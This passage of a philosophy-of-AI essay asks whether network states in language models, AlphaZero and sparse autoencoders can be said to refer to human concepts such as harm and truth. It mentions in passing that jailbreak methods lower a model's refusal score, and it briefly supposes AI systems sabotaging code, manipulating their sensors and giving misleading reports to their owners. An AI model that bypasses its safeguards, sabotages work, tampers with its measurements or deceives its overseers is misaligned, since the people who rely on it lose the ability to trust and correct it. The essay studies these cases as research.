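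The best-known objection is a moral version of Putnam's Twin Earth, where the word "water" refers to a different liquid. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons proposed it in 1992, and *moral twin earth* (2011) gives a short statement of how it begins. With some details filled in, the argument runs:

1. Suppose natural facts about a community fix what its moral words refer to. For example, "right" might refer to whatever property regulates the community's praise and blame.
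2. On Earth, let that property be maximising happiness.
3. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "right" to praise, to blame and to decide what to do, but their practice follows certain duties instead.
4. So "right" refers to different properties on the two planets, and a visitor from Earth who calls a broken promise "right" doesn't contradict a local who denies it.
5. But they do seem to contradict each other. So natural facts of this kind don't fix what "right" refers to.

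The word "water" doesn't raise this problem, since nobody thinks the two planets disagree about what water is. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons 1996) argues that a realist who treats moral words like words for substances will end up a relativist. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* counts moral functionalism among the views under threat. Jackson could hope that both planets would reach the same morality after enough discussion, but nothing guarantees this.

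Some philosophers reply that the thought experiment is misleading, and that our sense that the two speakers disagree is not good evidence about what their words mean. Others say the words share a meaning because they have the same practical role. They then have to explain which property that role picks out, which is hard to do without taking sides between the two moralities. *Noncognitivists*, who hold that moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing facts, can say that the speakers disagree in attitude. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) treats the argument as a defence of noncognitivism and calls it a serious but mistaken challenge.

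Harm is an easier case than rightness because it has more descriptive content. If people on another planet said that poisonings were harmless and used the word "harm" only for bad table manners, we would translate their word as "rudeness". But if they agreed with us about poisonings and broken noses and also thought that insults harm the dead, we would say they had the same concept and a different opinion. So two systems with different moral principles can mean the same thing by "harm", provided they agree on enough of the central cases and both treat harm as something to avoid.

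Beckers and colleagues' definition suggests describing such disagreements as cases where both sides use the same definition with different defaults. But if each community's default is correct for that community, an act can be harmful relative to one and harmless relative to the other. Johansson and Risberg object to this sort of relativity. A doctor must either end the patient's life or not, and can't do it relative to one standard while refraining relative to another, so it is hard to see how harm of this kind could give anyone a reason to act.

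### What a "harmful" label records

Researchers who look for a representation of harm in a network usually start with two lists of requests, one that a chatbot should refuse and one that it should answer, and rarely with any of these accounts. The labels therefore reflect a content policy, not whether anyone was harmed. Since the requests haven't hurt anybody, "harmful" means at most that an answer might contribute to harm.

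Even whether a chatbot's answer does harm can depend on the account of harm. Suppose a user asks for dangerous information that he would otherwise find in a library within minutes. On the counterfactual account, the answer may do no harm, for the same reason that Al's punch did none. Content policies generally don't make an exception for such cases.

A direction found with such lists could track whether the model is about to refuse rather than whether the request is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took harmful requests from public safety tests and harmless ones mainly from a set of everyday instructions. They recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last of the fixed tokens that follow it, just before the model replies.

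At each place and layer, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model had refused, and those for harmless requests that it had answered. A new activation x gets the score:

s(x) = cos(x, harmful average) − cos(x, harmless average)

Here "cos" is the cosine of the angle between two activations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Refusal and harmfulness coincide in these averages, so the model's mistakes are the cases that help separate them. On average, harmless requests that a model had wrongly refused scored as harmless at the end of the request, but resembled refused requests just before the reply. Harmful requests that it had wrongly answered showed the opposite pattern.

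The averages hide a good deal of variation. Zhao and colleagues also used the score at the end of the request, averaged over layers, to classify individual requests. These are the percentages it got right:

| Model | Harmless requests the model refused | Harmful requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6 | 54.6 |

For each of the two newer models, over 40 per cent of the harmful requests it answered therefore scored as harmless. Perhaps the model answered these requests because it did not represent them as harmful, or perhaps they were borderline and the score differed from the human labels. Either way, the score and the model's behaviour are less independent than the averages suggest.

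The interventions give better evidence that there are two states. The difference between the averages at each place gives a direction, and in Llama 2 the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1. Shifting the representations of harmless requests along either direction could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94 per cent with the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

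Zhao and colleagues then added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A state that only produced refusals should push the model towards "No", while a state for harmfulness should push it towards "Certainly". For harmless requests, the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", and the harmfulness direction tended to change it to "Certainly". They also report that some methods of bypassing a model's safeguards lower the refusal score while the harmfulness score often stays high.

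### Damage, policy, wording or refusal

These results are evidence that the harmfulness direction does not track likely refusal, though the evidence is weaker for the newer models. They are also evidence that it does not track alarming wording. Many of the wrongly refused requests only sound dangerous, like a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room, and the score classified most of them correctly. Other states in a network may well track wording. Zhao and colleagues cite Yeo and colleagues (2025), who found sparse autoencoder features for harmfulness that often corresponded to dangerous trigger words.

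It is much less clear whether the direction tracks damage to people or violation of a policy. Asking whether a request "could cause harm" doesn't help, because a chatbot may have learned to use the word "harm" with the meaning it has in its developers' policy. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. This could be because the models represent different kinds of damage in detail, or because they learned a list of prohibited topics with little in common.

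Models without safety training can help here, because they have no refusals that could be mistaken for harm. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied three such models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and trained a separate probe for each of six areas of morality that some psychologists distinguish, one of which is care and harm. Another language model wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each area, each matching a sentence with moral content to a neutral one.

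The cosines between the six directions would be close to 1 if the models only had a general detector for moral content, and close to 0 if the areas had nothing in common. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a similar set of non-moral concepts. The directions are therefore distinct but share something, which might be moral content or, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, emotional intensity. The theory behind the six areas also predicts that care, fairness and liberty group together. He found no evidence of that, but his test could not have reached the usual standard of significance, because there are only ten ways to divide six areas into two groups of three.

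The care and harm probe learned to distinguish sentences about care or harm from neutral ones. It could do this without distinguishing kindness from cruelty, so it isn't yet a probe for harm specifically. It also had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences, so it could have fitted almost any labels. Resampling the training pairs tested how stable the directions were, but a stable direction can still track a property other than the intended one.

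To distinguish damage from policy violation, researchers would need to test requests that involve one without the other. A company might forbid its chatbot to write an explicit story about two consenting adults, which injures nobody, but allow it to draft a polite letter evicting an elderly tenant in winter. If the story scored high on a direction and the letter scored low, "prohibited" would be a better label for that direction than "harmful". The letter would also be a useful test because people who agree about every physical effect of the eviction may still disagree about whether the landlord harms the tenant or only stops benefiting her. Without such results, "the kind of request a chatbot is supposed to refuse" is the best label for the direction that Zhao and colleagues found.

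## When no human concept fits

Anyone can understand a clumsy label like "the kind of request a chatbot is supposed to refuse", but a network might also sort things in a way that no human phrase describes, however long. None of its states would then be a good candidate for "truth" or "harm", and it would be unclear how people could say what those states are about.

### Alien content

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, describe two ways an AI system could differ from us. It could have *alien content*, meaning that its states or outputs are about things for which we have no concept. It could also have an *alien metasemantics*, meaning that its states get their content in a different way from ours. A system could have either without the other. For example, it might represent tumours as malignant, which is familiar content, but do so because of facts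 that play no part in fixing what our own words mean.

In one example of alien content, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. A data-mining system processes medical records, weather reports, court rulings and traffic data, and identifies one crucial factor. It finds this factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high air pressure. The factor may be an unknown disease that we only need to name, or it might cut across "disease", "violence" and every other category we have. Even in the second case, we would know that the system was sorting things into a category, and we might learn the category from examples. We might not know even that much about a system that drew maps by methods it kept redesigning.

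The argument for alien metasemantics starts with how human names refer. On Kripke's view, "Gödel" refers to the man at the start of a chain of uses of the name. Cappelen and Dever think this is partly because of how we treat names, and that names would work differently in the language of a community that ignored their history. If the facts that fix reference can vary between human communities, they can presumably also vary between people and machines. For instance, a theory based on speakers' intentions can't apply unchanged to a system that has no intentions.

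Not every unfamiliar account of how content is fixed is plausible. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because rocks get their content from the position of their quartz crystals. They reject this because the crystals don't explain why the rock's supposed statement would be true in some weather and false in other weather. When the content itself is alien, they suggest asking what content is for. In people, it lets us assess actions and reasoning as good or bad. An unfamiliar way of fixing content is plausible if it yields something that can do a similar job for the system.

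A follower of Davidson might object that a determined interpreter can always find some translation. Cappelen and Dever reply that an interpreter may recognise that a system is sorting things intelligently and still find no human category that matches its sorting. Davidson's method also requires beliefs and desires, which the system may not have.

Cappelen and Dever think that communication, or something close to it, would still be possible. One method, *bridging*, is to find a human concept that resembles the alien one, overlaps with it or plays a corresponding role. "Ouch" expresses pain without reporting it, but someone who hears it as "I am in pain" will understand well enough for most purposes. The other method, *integration*, is to acquire the alien concept ourselves. We could introduce the word "gloobish" and let the system determine what it applies to. Defining it as "has whatever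 feature makes the system's red light flash" would be easy but gain us little, since we could define a word in the same way from a Greek sentence we couldn't read. We would want the word to mean the feature itself, which they admit is much harder because we would first have to know how the system's states get their content.

So their optimism depends on AI systems not being too different from us. People build these systems for human purposes and train them to distinguish things that people care about, such as malignant and benign tumours. That is a good reason to expect some overlap between their concepts and ours, but we need experiments to find out how much.

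### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in the program's network that human players lack, and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations of the game. The researchers took the activations along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, and along a worse one, z⁻. They then searched for a direction v, with as few nonzero numbers as possible, such that at each step:

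v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

Such a direction may represent something that the preferred plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces. (For things that a plan avoids, they reversed the inequality.)

They then removed most of the directions they had found. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and checked whether that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the directions. To test whether a concept was novel, they checked whether they could reconstruct its direction better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. This eliminated 27.1 per cent of those that remained.

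Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on 13 of the surviving concepts, three or four each. They first tried to solve puzzles by themselves, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles with no explanation in words, and finally tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
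|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero puts a bishop on a square where a pawn can immediately chase it away. The bishop retreats to the square where the grandmaster would have put it in the first place, but the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally consider a bad trade, and still come out ahead.

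Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have improved partly because the examples primed them to look for strange moves. The researchers compared the earlier AlphaZero's progress in training with its progress when trained on random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. It's also unclear what the grandmasters learned, since two players can choose the same move for different reasons. The researchers say it may not be obvious what two puzzles for the same concept have in common.

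The study seems to me better evidence that AlphaZero integrates familiar ideas than that it has deeply alien ones. Luring a pawn forward is a familiar idea, but the way AlphaZero combined such ideas surprised the grandmasters. These concepts are therefore more like the unnamed disease than like a factor that cuts across all our categories. The method was also unlikely to find anything stranger, because the researchers discarded every concept that another network couldn't learn from examples.

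Other studies of chess programs have had mixed results. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, although it had never trained on human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a different chess network for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. Their probes were up to 85 per cent accurate in early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent accurate in deep ones. They conclude that the deeper representations are increasingly alien. But the deep layers may no longer need information about who controls the centre if the choice of move is nearly complete, so the drop could mean only that the network has discarded this information. To show that alien representations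 have replaced it, researchers would have to identify those representations.

### Features that split or have holes

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, seem to provide more evidence of mismatch, because their directions often cover only part of a human concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a simple concept, the first letter of a word, mainly in the language model Gemma 2 2B.

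One autoencoder had two directions for words that start with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase letter. This is *feature splitting*, and it does little harm as long as researchers find all the pieces. *Feature absorption* is worse. Another autoencoder had a direction that responded to most words starting with S, but not to "short", because a separate direction for that word had absorbed the information about its first letter. Switching off the "short" direction made the model much less able to name the letter, but had little effect once the researchers had removed the part of it that pointed along "starts with S".

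The reason is that an autoencoder pays a penalty for the directions it uses. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for whatever else is distinctive about "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles, and that the activation for "short" is s + w. The autoencoder can reproduce it in two ways:

- with s and w separately, each at strength 1, for a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2
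- with one merged direction, (s + w)/√2, at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41

Both are exact, so the merged direction wins, and the general direction for S stays silent on "short".

To check that an autoencoder could cause this by itself, Chanin and colleagues used artificial data made from four known features, so no network's strange categories could be responsible. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only in the presence of another, the direction for the broader feature failed to activate whenever the narrower one was present. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and ordinary linear probes identified first letters better than any of the autoencoders' directions did.

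How finely a concept splits also depends on the size of the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) reports that adding directions from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one can supply information that the smaller one missed. But many directions in larger autoencoders break down into combinations of directions from smaller ones, so the larger autoencoder's directions aren't all basic units.

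Holes like the one at "short" are therefore mostly evidence about the autoencoder. Other splits may not be artefacts. The narrow truth directions that Ying and colleagues found, for example, came from probes, which don't have the autoencoder's reason for merging directions. Interventions would be better evidence. If changing one such direction affects only the network's answers about cities, and changing another affects only its answers about numbers, the split is probably in the network itself.

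### Carrying a goal into new categories

Mismatched categories are a practical problem when giving a machine a goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its *ontology*, its model of what exists. Suppose its goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic or even clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious what the goal requires. Finding what the old categories correspond to in the new model is the *ontology identification problem*.

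One could avoid the problem by defining goals in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the room's temperature rather than the thermometer reading, which the agent might learn to manipulate.

He proposes looking for a translation φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. If U gives the value of each old state under the old goal, the new goal gives each new state x the value U(φ(x)). The best translation lets each model reproduce the other's predictions most accurately. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and then discovers that there are five. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, and the translation preserves this goal. But the translation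 maps the new middle cell about half to the old second cell and half to the old third.

That didn't matter for his goal, but it matters for others. Suppose the goal was to stand in the right half of the corridor, and that three principles define the halves:

- Every cell is in exactly one half.
- Each half is an unbroken stretch that includes its own end.
- The halves are the same size.

No division of five cells satisfies all three. If we insist on the first two, the closest fits put the middle cell in the right half or in the left half. Each is the mirror image of the other, so no weighting of the principles that treats left and right alike can favour one of them. With de Blanc's translation, the middle cell gets half credit:

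| Value of standing in cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cell in the right half | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle cell in the left half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| De Blanc's translation | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Half credit lets the agent act, but it doesn't reveal what the goal meant. From the middle cell, the agent will move right if the penalty for a step is 0.4, because 1 − 0.4 is more than 0.5, but it will stay if the penalty is 0.6. It would stay in both cases under the first translation and move in both under the second.

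The vault problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is a later version of de Blanc's problem, and it is harder because the vault's owners can't write out both lists of cells, as he could. They have only some examples of what they mean by "the diamond is in the vault" and a network whose categories nobody has listed.

### Four responses

The strictest response to a mismatch is to say that our term has no referent in the network. This claim concerns only the network, since people can suffer harm whether or not any network represents it. If no state reaches the threshold for "harm", withholding the label discourages people from relying on a representation that isn't there. But withholding it also discards useful information. The agent in the corridor still has good instructions for four of the five cells, and refusing to translate "right half" would leave it with none. Cappelen and Dever make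 a related point about Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm people. Even if an AI system lacks our concept of harm, we could look for one of its own concepts that depends on facts about human flourishing, and try to state the rule with that.

We could instead say that the term refers partially to several candidates, as Field said of "mass". This suits the corridor well, since "cell 5 is in the right half" is true on both translations and "cell 3 is in the right half" is neither true nor false. The drawback is that an agent standing in cell 3 still has to act. Partial reference also suits only rivals that each fit most of the role. The two directions for L aren't rivals, because each covers part of the concept, so it makes more sense to say that "starts with L" refers to the two together.

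A third option is to coin a new term for the network's category, which avoids forcing it into one of ours. Physicists did this for the two kinds of mass, and Schut and colleagues say that a truly novel chess concept may need a new word. But a researcher could easily coin a word for "starts with S but isn't 'short'" and so name a fault in the autoencoder. There should first be evidence that the network itself uses the category. Even with a well-chosen word, we still wouldn't know how to respond when the category appears. If a monitor labels a plan "gloobish", the monitor's owners still need to know whether gloobish plans hurt people, which again requires bridging.

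The last response is to give up on reference and keep whatever predicts and controls behaviour. A pragmatist can argue that this is enough for safety. If suppressing a certain direction reliably stops a system from sabotaging code, its operators have what they need, whatever the direction is about. Philosophers don't agree on what fixes content, and many of their theories differ only on networks that behave identically, so it would be reckless to delay safety work until they do. Leask similarly advises researchers to choose the autoencoder size that suits their task, even if autoencoders don't find the network's true units.

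The pragmatist's view is right about much practical work, but "reliably" needs support. Operators have tested the direction on some cases and want to know about others. If the direction tracks truth, it should respond differently to an unpopular fact than if it tracks approval, so anyone predicting its response must choose between the two hypotheses. The pragmatist can reply that this is only more prediction, but the pragmatist is then asking which property the direction tracks across untested cases, which is most of what the rest of us meant by asking what it refers to.

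The pragmatist's case is weakest when people use the system to learn something they can't check. The human simulator is as good as an honest reporter if the vault's owners only want to predict the camera image or their own conclusions, but they bought the system to find out whether the diamond was there.
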